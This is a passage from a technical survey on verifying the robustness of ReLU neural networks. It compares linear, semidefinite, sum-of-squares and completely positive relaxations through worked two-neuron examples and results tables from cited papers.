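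More recent networks have much smaller shares of unstable neurons. In *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) used α,β-CROWN to measure these shares in a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 2/255. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images, left 16.7% of the neurons unstable. Certified training, which includes proven bounds in the training objective, left far fewer. The certified networks include ones trained with IBP, which is based on interval arithmetic, and MTL-IBP, a newer method. Han and Kim list another under the name CTBench, a library and benchmark for certified training.

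| Training | Unstable neurons | Accuracy on clean images | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 16.74% | 80.13% | 36.70% |
| IBP | 1.45% | 61.47% | 49.50% |
| MTL-IBP | 7.43% | 71.52% | 57.00% |
| CTBench (library) | 5.71% | 70.99% | 58.30% |
| Grafting (Han and Kim) | 5.08% | 73.16% | 51.60% |

*Grafting* replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions and then continues training. This changes the network, whereas the substitution described above only rewrites the verification problem. But a grafted neuron is linear for every input, so a semidefinite program could eliminate it in the same way as an always-on neuron.

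A network with fewer unstable neurons does not always have more verified images. The IBP network has by far the smallest share of unstable neurons in the table, but the CTBench network has almost nine percentage points higher verified accuracy because it is more accurate to begin with.

The share of unstable neurons alone is also a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. An adversarially trained network with 17 million parameters had 17.3% unstable neurons, about the same share as the small network, but its verified accuracy was 0.2%. At the same percentage, a larger network has more unstable neurons, and each needs a relaxation or a case split.

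When Han and Kim retrained the small network by grafting for ε = 8/255, its share of unstable neurons rose from 5.1% to 14.3%. Retraining also changed the weights, so the rise is not due to the radius alone.

### Penalties that make neurons stable

Training can also directly encourage neurons to be stable. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) traces this idea to Xiao and colleagues (2019), who wanted to speed up exact verification. Exact solvers based on integer programming need a yes/no variable for each unstable neuron but not for stable ones.

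*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes two such penalties. The earlier one depends on the product lu, which is negative only for unstable neurons. The magnitude of lu is twice the area of the triangle relaxation, so reducing it also tightens the linear relaxation. The newer penalty uses the smaller of |l| and u, which is the distance to the nearest stable interval. For our neuron on [−0.3, 0.7], this distance is 0.3, and training would push the lower bound up towards zero.

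Han and Kim add a penalty on the slope of the triangle's upper line, s = u/(u − l), intended to push s towards 0 or 1. The printed formula, 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), is smallest at s = 0, so it favours neurons that are always off. These are better for a semidefinite program than neurons that are always on, because removing them creates no products between distant layers.

Grafting with this penalty, together with measures that make the weights sparser, reduced the share of unstable neurons from 17.3% to 1.2% in the network with 17 million parameters. Verified accuracy rose from 0.2% to 51.4%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 89.6% to 68.9%.

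Stability training thus makes semidefinite programs smaller but also less necessary. With so few unstable neurons, linear relaxations leave little error for a semidefinite program to remove, and a case search has fewer neurons to split.

### How depth affects stability

Bounds usually become looser with depth, which makes more neurons appear unstable. But later layers may also respond less to the exact form of a small change in the input.

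Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. They studied networks with seven layers of 200 neurons and generated many verification problems from each image by letting different sets of 1 to 30 pixels change. For each layer, they counted the neurons that were stable in at least a given share of these problems. As they raised the required share, the count usually fell fastest in the first layer. In CIFAR-10 networks with standard or adversarial training, however, many early neurons remained stable across problems.

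This measures whether the same neurons stay stable from one problem to the next, not the share of stable neurons in a single problem, so it cannot show which effect of depth is stronger. It does suggest that much of a reduced program could be reused for similar problems, particularly in the later layers. Das and colleagues also found that no neuron was always on in some of an image's problems and always off in others, so a neuron that stays stable would keep the same substitution.

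## What does the quadratic relaxation capture that neuron-by-neuron linear relaxations miss?

Stable neurons are linear, so two relaxations of the same network differ mainly on the unstable ones. For a single unstable neuron, the triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the semidefinite relaxation. Any advantage of the quadratic constraints must therefore come from constraining several neurons jointly.

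### A limit that no choice of lines can pass

Suppose a verifier relaxes each ReLU separately, replacing its graph on [l, u] with a convex set of pairs (y, z) that contains the graph. The triangle is the smallest such set, so all the others contain it. The verifier's bound on the smallest margin therefore can't be higher than the bound from the linear program with triangles and the same intervals. Salman, Yang and colleagues call this limit the *convex relaxation barrier* in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

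A verifier cannot avoid the barrier by keeping each equation z = max(0, y) exact, attaching a multiplier to it and searching for the best multipliers. Salman and colleagues prove that this gives the same value as the program with triangles. The two values are equal because, with the multipliers fixed, each ReLU contributes a separate small minimisation of a linear function, and a linear function has the same minimum over a graph as over the graph's convex hull.

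### How far the best triangle program falls short

To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed it for real networks, using more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. Most of that time went into computing the intervals. Poor values of l and u could have caused a loose result, so they solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, before solving one for each rival class.

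The table shows some of their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Each figure estimates the *robust error*, the share of test images that the network gets wrong after the worst allowed change. An attack gives a lower limit on this error, and a verifier gives an upper limit. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour, so it often gives only a range. The fast method uses the same kind of lines but chooses its multipliers by a simple rule.

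| Hidden layers and training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best triangle program | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100, adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| 1 × 500, adversarial | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| 2 × 100, ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| 2 × 100, with a linear relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

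For the first network, that computation lowers the fast method's figure by about ten percentage points. At least 27 of the remaining points are due to the relaxation itself, because the exact solver proves that the error is at most 34.37%.

A second experiment measured the largest ε that each method could certify on ten images per data set. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified ε. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2.

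The last row of the table is the exception because training against a linear relaxation produces a network on which that relaxation is nearly tight. The barrier therefore matters little there, as Salman and colleagues accept. It is mainly a problem for people verifying a network that someone else trained for another purpose.

### Two neurons, three answers

Raghunathan and colleagues give the smallest example of coupling. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the pre-activations are y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the objective is to maximise z₁ + z₂. Because this is a maximisation, a smaller upper bound is better.

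It helps to write t = 2z − y for each neuron. A real ReLU has t = |y|. Since y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁,

z₁ + z₂ = x₁ + (t₁ + t₂)/2.

The first term is at most 1, so the answer depends on how large t₁ + t₂ can get.

**The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2.** The sum |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so t₁ + t₂ ≤ 2 and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + 1 = 2. At the input (1, 0), both outputs equal 1, so the bound is attained.

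The triangle relaxation gives 3. Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], so the triangle's upper line is z ≤ 1 + y/2, which is equivalent to t ≤ 2. Both neurons can reach this limit at once, so t₁ + t₂ can be 4. The program attains its maximum at the input (1, 0) with z₁ = z₂ = 1.5.

**The semidefinite relaxation gives 1 + √2, about 2.414.** The lifted complementarity equality makes the mean of t² equal to P[y²]. Adding the two neurons gives

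P[t₁²] + P[t₂²] = P[(x₁ + x₂)²] + P[(x₁ − x₂)²] = 2P[x₁²] + 2P[x₂²] ≤ 4,

because the lifted input constraints limit P[x₁²] and P[x₂²] to 1. The square of a mean is at most the mean of the square, so the means obey t₁² + t₂² ≤ 4. On a circle of radius 2, the largest possible sum of the coordinates is 2√2, which gives the bound 1 + √2.

The relaxation attains this bound. Fix x₁ = 1, let x₂ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and set

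z₁ = ½(1 + x₂) + 1/√2, z₂ = ½(1 − x₂) + 1/√2.

Then y₁ is 2 or 0 and z₁ is 1.707 or 0.707. The product z₁(z₁ − y₁) is −0.5 in one case and 0.5 in the other, so its mean is zero and the pair is feasible for the program. The second neuron behaves the same way with the cases swapped. Each output has mean 1.207.

In the (t₁, t₂) plane, the triangle relaxations allow a square of side 2. The semidefinite program reduces this to a quarter disc of radius 2, and the true values lie below the line t₁ + t₂ = 2. Adding the triangle constraints to the semidefinite program doesn't help here, since the quarter disc already lies inside the square.

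### Where the coupling comes from

The matrix P has an entry for the product x₁x₂, and the two neurons use it with opposite signs:

P[y₁²] = P[x₁²] + 2P[x₁x₂] + P[x₂²],

P[y₂²] = P[x₁²] − 2P[x₁x₂] + P[x₂²].

The error at the first neuron can be largest when x₁ and x₂ vary together, but then y₂ hardly varies, so the error at the second neuron must be close to zero. The linear program has no variable for x₁x₂, so it allows the largest error at both neurons at once.

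The effect is visible even at a fixed input. At x₁ = x₂ = ½, the true outputs are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. The triangles allow any z₁ from 1 to 1.5 combined with any z₂ from 0 to 1. The semidefinite program also requires

(z₁ − ½)² + z₂² ≤ 1,

so z₁ can reach 1.5 only if z₂ is 0, and z₂ can never exceed 0.866.

### The gap can grow with the size of the network

The difference between 3 and 2.414 with two neurons is modest, but Raghunathan and colleagues prove that it can become much larger. They take d inputs between −1 and 1 and one hidden layer of m neurons without biases. Every weight is +1 or −1, chosen independently with equal probability, and the quantity to maximise is the sum of all m outputs. The linear bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times (m√d + d√m) with probability at least 1 − e^−(m+d). If m = d, the ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite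 bound therefore grows at least as fast as √d.

Each pre-activation ranges over [−d, d], so at the input 0 the linear triangle relaxation allows each neuron to output d/2, and all m neurons can do so simultaneously.

For the semidefinite half, recall that P[z²] is at most P[y²] for each neuron. Let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. Then

Σ P[zᵢ²] ≤ Σ P[yᵢ²] ≤ ‖W‖² Σ P[xⱼ²] ≤ ‖W‖² d.

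If the squares of m numbers add up to at most S, the numbers add up to at most √(mS). So the sum of the outputs is at most √m · √d · ‖W‖. When the entries of W are random signs, ‖W‖ is at most a constant times √m + √d, and substituting this bound gives the stated rate.

For d = 784 and m = 500, a random matrix W has ‖W‖ close to √m + √d, or about 50. The semidefinite bound is therefore at most about 31,500, while the linear bound is at least 196,000. The true maximum is typically at least about 14,000, because the pre-activations alone add up to about that much when each input is set to the sign of the sum of its outgoing weights. So the semidefinite bound is at most a little over twice the true maximum, while the linear bound is several times too high.

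The conditions do a lot of work in this theorem:

- Random weights make the neurons respond to different directions of the input, so no single input can push all of them far. If all m neurons had the same weights, one input would drive every output to d, the true maximum would be md, and there would be no gap at all.
- A box centred at zero makes every neuron unstable with a symmetric interval. Many neurons are stable on the small boxes that robustness questions use, and the triangle is exact for those.
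- Because all the output weights are +1, the errors of all the neurons push the bound in the same direction.

Trained networks don't meet these conditions exactly, and many have more than one hidden layer. The theorem therefore shows how large the gap can be, but doesn't predict its size for a particular network.

### Input sets that couple the neurons themselves

The shape of the input set matters as well. A box lets each input vary independently, whereas a ball limits the sum of the squared changes. According to Chiu and colleagues, the usual lines are essentially the best possible per neuron on a box, but on a ball in n dimensions they can be looser than necessary by a factor of up to √n. The usual construction first encloses the ball in a box, whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

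For example, let 100 neurons each receive one input, zᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ), with Σxᵢ² ≤ 1. The largest possible sum of the outputs is 10, reached when every input is 0.1. The triangle relaxation on [−1, 1] gives zᵢ ≤ (xᵢ + 1)/2, and since the inputs sum to at most 10, its bound is (10 + 100)/2 = 55. The semidefinite relaxation replaces the 100 with Σ√P[xᵢ²], which the lifted ball constraint limits to 10, so its bound is (10 + 10)/2 = 10, which is exact.

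Chiu and colleagues derive improved lines from this kind of argument. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, these lines raised the verified accuracy under ball-shaped changes from 2.5% to 63.5%. Part of this gain was available with less computation, since multiplying the layers' stretch factors together already verified 47.5%.

### The 2018 experiment on MNIST

Raghunathan and colleagues tested their relaxation on three fully connected networks, none of them trained with it in mind. The "gradient" and "linear" networks each have one hidden layer and are named after the bound used to train them. The "adversarial" network has four layers and was trained on images attacked with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

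Each method was applied to the same 1,000 test images at ε = 0.1. The table lists the share of images each method failed to certify, alongside the error under attack.

| | Gradient network | Linear network | Adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear relaxation | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

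The gradient bound and the linear relaxation each do well on the network trained for them and fail on the network trained for the other. The semidefinite relaxation does well on all three networks. It even beats each of the other two methods on the network trained for that method, though it beats the linear relaxation there by only two percentage points.

The 97% in the first column is the clearest evidence of the barrier in this experiment. With one hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives exact pre-activation intervals, so the failure isn't due to poor intervals. The 100% in the last column is harder to interpret because both relaxations used interval arithmetic in all layers of that network to keep the comparison fair, and a linear program with better intervals might have certified some images.

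It is also unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to the semidefinite relaxation. The adversarial network's true error could be anywhere from 9% to 18%. After the attack, the average margin was 4.5 on the images the relaxation certified and only 1.2 on the others, so a stronger attack might succeed on some of the uncertified images.

The experiment used small networks and one easy data set, and the linear method in the comparison was a basic triangle relaxation from 2018. The results support the claim that coupling between neurons matters when the network wasn't trained to suit the verifier. The experiment didn't test whether the advantage holds on larger or convolutional networks, or against linear methods that get past the barrier in other ways.

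### Linear methods that pass the barrier

The barrier only applies to methods that relax each ReLU as a function of its pre-activation alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, by Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, still relaxes one neuron at a time, but as a function of all its inputs. In the two-neuron example, this adds the inequalities

z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

Both inequalities are easy to check, since x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. Adding them gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, which is the true maximum. So on this example, which was meant to show the strength of the semidefinite relaxation, a linear program gives a tighter bound.

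In the random-weights example, however, only a method that treats neurons jointly can give a bound on the sum smaller than md/2. For any one neuron, the input that matches the signs of its weights and the opposite input average to 0, and their outputs average to d/2. Every convex relaxation of that neuron alone must allow this pair of averages, even if it uses all the inputs. The average input is 0 for every neuron, so the relaxations allow all m outputs to be d/2 at once, and the bound on the sum is at least md/2.

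A neuron may have exponentially many of these inequalities, but the algorithm finds the most violated one in linear time and adds it only when needed. The table compares the resulting program, OptC2V, with the triangle program and with kPoly, which relaxes several neurons jointly. It shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified, and the last column counts the images that the network classified correctly both before and after an attack.

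| Network | Triangles | OptC2V | kPoly | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

Both methods more than double the triangle program's count on the first network, yet they still leave nearly half of the last column unverified.

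*Multi-neuron relaxations* such as kPoly add linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of a group of neurons in the same layer. For the two-neuron example, the single constraint z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 would be enough. Computing such constraints for all neurons is slow, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses a heuristic to select a small subset of neurons for them and keeps single-neuron bounds for the rest.

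Splitting into cases also gets past the barrier. In the two-neuron example, splitting only the first neuron leaves the bound at 3, because when that neuron is on, the input (1, 1) gives z₁ = 2 and the triangle still allows z₂ = 1. Splitting the second neuron as well makes each case linear and lowers the bound to 2. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) makes this fast by giving each assumption, such as y ≥ 0, its own non-negative multiplier and including these multipliers in linear bound propagation.

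*Beta-CROWN* reports higher verified accuracy than kPoly, OptC2V and a newer multi-neuron method, PRIMA, on all nine networks of one comparison. On seven other networks, one for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10, it also beat the semidefinite verifier SDP-FO on average, in about a thousandth of the time. The SDP-FO figures come from its own paper and cover the same 200 images. These results are a serious argument against semidefinite relaxations for box-shaped input sets. Even where their coupling gives a tighter bound, a verifier may gain more by using the same time to split the problem into smaller cases and compute a loose bound for each.

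The two approaches can also be combined. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that for any fixed convex relaxation and any error threshold, some ReLU network makes the relaxation's error exceed the threshold. It calls this result a "universal convex barrier". As worded, the result also covers semidefinite relaxations. The paper concludes that convex relaxations should be used within a case search, where multi-neuron relaxations need fewer cases than single-neuron ones. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) had already presented such a verifier, using linear constraints.

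## When is the relaxation exact, and what closes the gap when it is not?

Unless P = NP, no relaxation solvable in polynomial time is exact for every ReLU network, but the semidefinite relaxation is exact for some verification problems. This happens when one of its optimal moment matrices P has rank one. Such a matrix equals vvᵀ for some vector v, so it describes an actual input and the outputs the network computes from it. In the geometric picture, the vectors for all the variables are then *collinear* with **e**, which we can check by testing whether P[x²] = P[x]² for every variable x.

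Zhang calls the relaxation tight only if the rank-one solution is also unique. When there are several optimal matrices, an interior-point solver converges to one with the highest rank. The bound is still correct, but we can't recover the worst input from the solution.

### One neuron

Even a single neuron can have a gap. Let y range over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, and maximise z. The true maximum is u. The relaxation allows everything below the curve

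z ≤ (y + √((l + u)y − lu))/2,

which passes through the point (u, u). Its slope there is (3u + l)/(4u), so if l is below −3u, the curve is already falling at y = u and its highest point lies above u. On [−5, 1], the relaxation's maximum is 1.125, at y = 0.25.

Azuma and colleagues prove exactness for one neuron under the stricter condition l + u ≥ 0, which means that the midpoint of the interval is not negative. They first fix the output vector **z** and find the permitted input vector closest to the centre of the input interval. Under the midpoint condition, that vector is **z** itself, apart from a shift by the bias. So **z** can be any vector with non-negative height in a ball around a point on the line through **e**. The highest point of the ball lies on that line, and so does a point at the lowest permitted height, so an optimal solution is collinear.

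The result extends to a layer of neurons on a box if the weight matrix is diagonal. Each neuron then has an input of its own, and the problem splits into one-neuron problems. (With the triangle cut, a single neuron is exact on every interval, whatever its midpoint.)

Azuma and colleagues also state a theorem for one hidden layer and a ball-shaped input set, without any condition on the weights or biases. The theorem can't be right as stated in the April 2025 version. A ball in one dimension is an interval, so the theorem would cover an input between −3 and 3 with a bias of −2, which gives the interval [−5, 1] from the example above. The proof replaces each vector by its component along **e** and treats the result as permitted. In the example, this replacement gives y = 0.25 and z = 1.125, which violates z(z − y) = 0. The theorem needs at least a condition on the biases.

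### One hidden layer, and why a second layer breaks exactness

Zhang studies a different problem from the usual margin problem. Given a starting input and a target output, he looks for the input nearest to the start whose output lies within a distance ρ of the target. For one neuron with start s and target c, the problem is

minimise |y − s| subject to |z − c| ≤ ρ.

The relaxation is exact if and only if ρ ≥ |c| or ρ < c/(1 − min{0, s/c}). For c = 1 and s = −1, it is loose when ½ ≤ ρ < 1. At ρ = ¾, the output must reach 0.25, so the true distance is 1.25. The relaxation gives 1.146 because it allows the vector **y** to tilt.

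The proof is geometric. For a fixed **y**, the permitted output vectors fill a cap of a sphere. The vectors **y** whose cap comes within ρ of the target form a region bounded by a hyperbola rotated about the direction of **e**. The relaxation projects the starting point onto this region. If 0 < ρ < c, the nearest point lies on the axis exactly when c − s < c²/ρ. Starting points farther away project to points off the axis.

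For a hidden layer with weight matrix W, Zhang gives two sufficient conditions. One is trivial, since it says that the starting input already meets the target. The other uses the number κ = ‖W‖² ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞ and the smallest target output c_min, and requires

ρ < c_min/(2(1 + κ)) and ‖Ws − c‖∞ < c_min²/(2ρκ),

where s and c are now vectors. This is more restrictive than it may look. The inverse exists only if the rows of W are linearly independent, so the layer can't have more neurons than inputs. Since κ is at least 1, ρ is below a quarter of the smallest target output. Every permitted output is then positive and every neuron is on, so the exact problem is already convex. The theorem shows that the relaxation does not spoil this easy case.

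Zhang explains what goes wrong with more layers by applying the ReLU twice in a row. The second application doesn't change the output, because ReLU(ReLU(y)) = ReLU(y), but it makes the relaxation looser. With one layer, the output vector has to lie in a ball around the target, and the ball's point nearest to the origin lies on the axis. With two layers, the first output vector only has to lie in a region bounded by a hyperbola. Some vectors in that region that are tilted away from the axis are hardly longer than the best vector on it, and their tilt can bring the input closer to the starting point.

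Zhang's experiments on handwritten digits agree with this. For each setting he solved 1,000 problems and counted a solution as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest. On a convolutional network, the success rate was 100% when he used only the first layer and 0% with two or more. The solver for this network searches only for low-rank solutions and could in principle miss one of rank one, although he found that it succeeded consistently when the relaxation was tight.

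The usual robustness question is the limit of this framework as ρ and the distance to the target both go to infinity. In that limit, the relaxation is generally loose even with one hidden layer. It can still be useful for attacks. In Zhang's test on a network with one layer of 50 neurons, all the inputs recovered from loose solutions were misclassified.

### The sum-of-squares hierarchy

A stronger relaxation may also be exact. DeepSDP's certificates multiply each constraint by a number and require the remainder to be a sum of squares. The *sum-of-squares hierarchy* also allows an inequality to be multiplied by any sum of squares and an equality by any polynomial, as long as no term has degree above 2k at level k. If the feasible set can be proved algebraically from the constraints to be bounded, the bounds converge to the true optimum as k grows.

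The second level already closes the gap for one neuron. For any u > 0,

u²(u − z) = z²(u − y) − z · z(z − y) + z(u − z)² + u(u − z)².

On the right-hand side, u − y ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0 are multiplied by squares, the complementarity equality is multiplied by z, and the last term is a positive multiple of a square. The right-hand side is therefore nonnegative whenever the constraints hold, so z ≤ u with no condition on l. On [−5, 1], this certificate proves z ≤ 1, while the first level proves only z ≤ 1.125.

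The drawback is the size of the matrix, which at level k has a row for every product of up to k variables. For the network with 784 pixels and 100 hidden neurons, the matrix has 885 rows at the first level and 392,055 at the second.

*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (July 2026) avoids most of this by using small separate certificates. It treats one hidden layer on a box, after removing the stable neurons. Two unstable neurons are linked if they share an input, and each neuron may have at most one link. The theorem states that the second level is exact if every linked pair also meets three conditions:

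- The shared inputs affect both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to a factor.
- Whatever values the shared inputs take, each neuron's private inputs can still switch it on or off.
- Any direct dependence of the objective on the pair's inputs uses only the shared sum and each neuron's private sum.

The proof first replaces the shared inputs by a single number t between −1 and 1. With t fixed, the two neurons are independent, and the convex hull of their graphs is a product of two triangles. Because the ends of each neuron's interval move linearly with t and stay on opposite sides of zero, the hull for the pair over all t is the convex hull of the products at t = −1 and t = 1. Any linear inequality that holds on this hull is a sum of inequalities that each involve one neuron. The proof then certifies these inequalities separately and adds the certificates.

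The worked example has four inputs between −1 and 1 and the pre-activations

½x₁ + x₂, −½x₁ + x₃, x₄ and x₂ + 2.

The first two neurons share x₁, the third is not linked to the others, and the fourth is always active. The maximum of z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃ + z₄ is 6.5, at the input (−1, 1, 1, −1). A solver found a second-level certificate for the first two neurons, with errors of at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in its coefficients.

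The last step of the general proof applies the one-neuron theorem of 2025 to objectives that include inputs, but the theorem covers only objectives that depend on the output alone. This extension fails at the first level. For the first neuron of the example, the true maximum of z₁ − ½x₁ − ¼x₂ is 0.75, but the standard relaxation gives at least 0.918. The second level may well close this gap, as it did numerically in the example, but the proof needs a separate argument to show this.

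Trained networks rarely meet the theorem's conditions. In a fully connected layer, every neuron normally depends on every input, so no neuron has private inputs and the second condition fails for any pair. The theorem then applies only if at most one neuron is unstable. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image, but all filters use the same patch at each position, so an unstable neuron typically shares inputs with many others.

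### Multiplying linear constraints

For most networks, then, the practical question is how much of the gap extra constraints can close. The options are easy to compare on the two-neuron example from the previous section, where y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ for inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2, and the standard relaxation gives 2.414.

If the linear constraints g ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0 hold at every true point, so does gh ≥ 0. Lifting turns this product into a linear constraint on P, P[gh] ≥ 0. The relaxation does not always imply this constraint, so adding it can tighten the relaxation. Adding such constraints is called the *reformulation-linearisation technique* (RLT). Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022) used it to tighten a layer-based semidefinite program. The quadratic bounds z² ≤ uz and v² ≤ −lv on a neuron's positive part z and negative part v = z − y also come from multiplying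 a lower bound by an upper bound.

In the false optimum of the two-neuron example, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When x₂ = 1, the first neuron has y₁ = 2 but z₁ = 1.707, so v₁ is −0.293. When x₂ = −1, v₁ is 0.707. The mean of v₁ is positive, so the point satisfies the standard relaxation. Multiplying v₁ ≥ 0 by the input constraint 1 + x₂ ≥ 0 gives a cut that requires the mean of v₁(1 + x₂) to be nonnegative. This product is −0.586 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its mean is negative and the cut removes the point.

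With this cut and its mirror image (1 − x₂)v₂ ≥ 0, the bound falls to √10 − 1, or about 2.162. The following identity proves it, where ω = 1 − 2/√10:

√10 − 1 − z₁ − z₂ = (√10/4)(1 − x₁²) + (√10/4)ω²(1 − x₂²) + (1 + x₂)v₁ + (1 − x₂)v₂ − (√10/2)(z₁v₁ + z₂v₂) + (√10/4)(x₁ + v₁ + v₂ − 4/√10)² + (√10/4)(v₁ − v₂ + ωx₂)².

The two cuts thus close about 60% of the gap. Further products don't help here, even those that involve the triangle lines, because the new optimum satisfies all of them. In a large network the difficulty is choosing which products to add, since m linear constraints give about m²/2 products.

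### Slope constraints between neurons

DeepSDP's optional slope constraint on a pair of neurons has the form

(z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂ − (y₁ − y₂)) ≤ 0.

In terms of the negative parts, this is (z₁ − z₂)(v₁ − v₂) ≤ 0. Multiplying out and using z₁v₁ = z₂v₂ = 0 leaves

z₁v₂ + z₂v₁ ≥ 0.

A slope constraint only requires the sum of two products to be non-negative, while RLT requires each product to be non-negative. In the two-neuron example, the slope constraint has no effect because both products already have a mean of 0.5 at the false optimum.

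The pairwise constraint helps most when two neurons have similar pre-activations. If y₁ = y₂, it becomes (z₁ − z₂)² ≤ 0, which forces the two outputs to agree in every outcome, not just on average. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs. Azuma and colleagues leave these constraints out of their exactness proofs because a relaxation that is exact without them stays exact when they are added.

### Working on the rank directly

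To guarantee rank one, the relaxation would also need the inequality P[x²] ≤ P[x]² for every variable, which is not convex. Some methods try to recover part of it. For example, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2023) added a nonlinear constraint to their program, which made it non-convex, and then solved a sequence of convex programs.

The sequential method of Ma and Sojoudi adds non-convex cuts by dividing the problem into cases. It splits the range of a quantity q into shorter intervals and takes the worst bound over them. The lifted interval bound on q is tighter on a shorter interval, so splitting the range limits P[q²] more strictly, and repeating the step shrinks the gap.

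In the two-neuron example, we can divide the range of x₂ at zero. In the right half, the constraint is P[x₂²] ≤ P[x₂], which excludes the false optimum, where P[x₂] is 0 and P[x₂²] is 1. The left half excludes it in the same way. The bound falls from 2.414 to about 2.19, but we have to solve two semidefinite programs. This kind of split can use any linear combination of the variables, unlike a split on a neuron's on/off state, so we can choose the direction in which the current solution departs most from rank one. The number of cases can still grow exponentially.

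### An exact convex program

The standard relaxation admits false points because it enforces z ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and zv = 0 only on average. If z and v were required to be non-negative in every outcome, zv would be too. A mean of zero would then force zv = 0 in every outcome, so every outcome would satisfy the ReLU.

Brown and colleagues turn this into an exact convex program. A matrix is *completely positive* if it is a sum of terms ppᵀ, where each vector p has only non-negative entries. Each p represents one outcome. They include non-negative slack variables for the input constraints alongside the parts z and v, and require P to be completely positive.

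The linear equations between layers must also hold in every outcome. For an equation aᵀp = b, the program imposes both the equation on the means and its squared version, so that the mean of (aᵀp − b)² is zero. This argument only requires P to be positive semidefinite.

The resulting *completely positive program* has the same optimal value as the original verification problem. Its solutions need not have rank one, because a solution can mix several worst-case inputs, but its mean then lies in the convex hull of the original problem's optimal points. Every constraint except complete positivity is linear, so that constraint accounts for all the difficulty of verification. Even testing whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, so convexity does not make the program tractable.

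### The doubly non-negative relaxation

A completely positive matrix is positive semidefinite, and all its entries are non-negative. Requiring only these two properties gives the *doubly non-negative relaxation*, which lies between the exact program and the standard one. It is also the first step of a hierarchy of approximations to complete positivity. For matrices with up to four rows, the two properties imply complete positivity, but larger matrices can have both without being completely positive.

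Because the slack variables are also entries of the matrix, the relaxation includes products of neurons with input constraints, such as (1 + x₂)v₁ ≥ 0. It is not exact on the two-neuron example, where it gives 2.162, the same bound as the two RLT cuts. The table also shows the effect of the single condition v₁v₂ ≥ 0.

| Relaxation of the two-neuron example | Bound on z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|
| Triangles | 3 |
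| Standard semidefinite | 2.414 |
| with the slope constraint | 2.414 |
| with v₁v₂ ≥ 0 | 2.309 |
| with the range of x₂ divided at zero | 2.19 |
| with the two RLT cuts | 2.162 |
| Doubly non-negative | 2.162 |
| Completely positive (exact) | 2 |

Zhang and colleagues, who did not prove the 2020 theorems, report that in an earlier test by Brown and colleagues, dropping the constraint that the entries be non-negative produced relative errors between 10² and 10⁴. This probably overstates the advantage over the standard relaxation. In this formulation, the bound on x² comes from requiring the product of the slack variables 1 − x and 1 + x to be non-negative, so dropping the constraint also removes that bound, which the standard relaxation imposes separately.

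The extra variables enlarge the matrix from 885 rows in the standard relaxation to more than 3,300. Each of the 784 pixels has a positive part, a negative part and two slack variables, and each of the 100 hidden neurons has two variables. More than five million distinct entries of the matrix must be non-negative.

### Random networks against exact values

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the doubly non-negative relaxation with exact values from an integer-programming solver. They drew all weights and biases at random between −1 and 1 and let two inputs range over [−1, 0.1]. Their first test used 100 networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons. They solved the relaxation with a low-rank method, which can stop at a suboptimal solution, and still matched the exact value in 95% of cases.

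They then varied the width of the hidden layer and, separately, the number of hidden layers, with four neurons in each, again using 100 networks per setting. The standard relaxation became looser as the networks grew wider and deeper. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact to within 10⁻⁴ in all but two instances. The low-rank solver found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the setting, so most of the remaining errors came from the solver.

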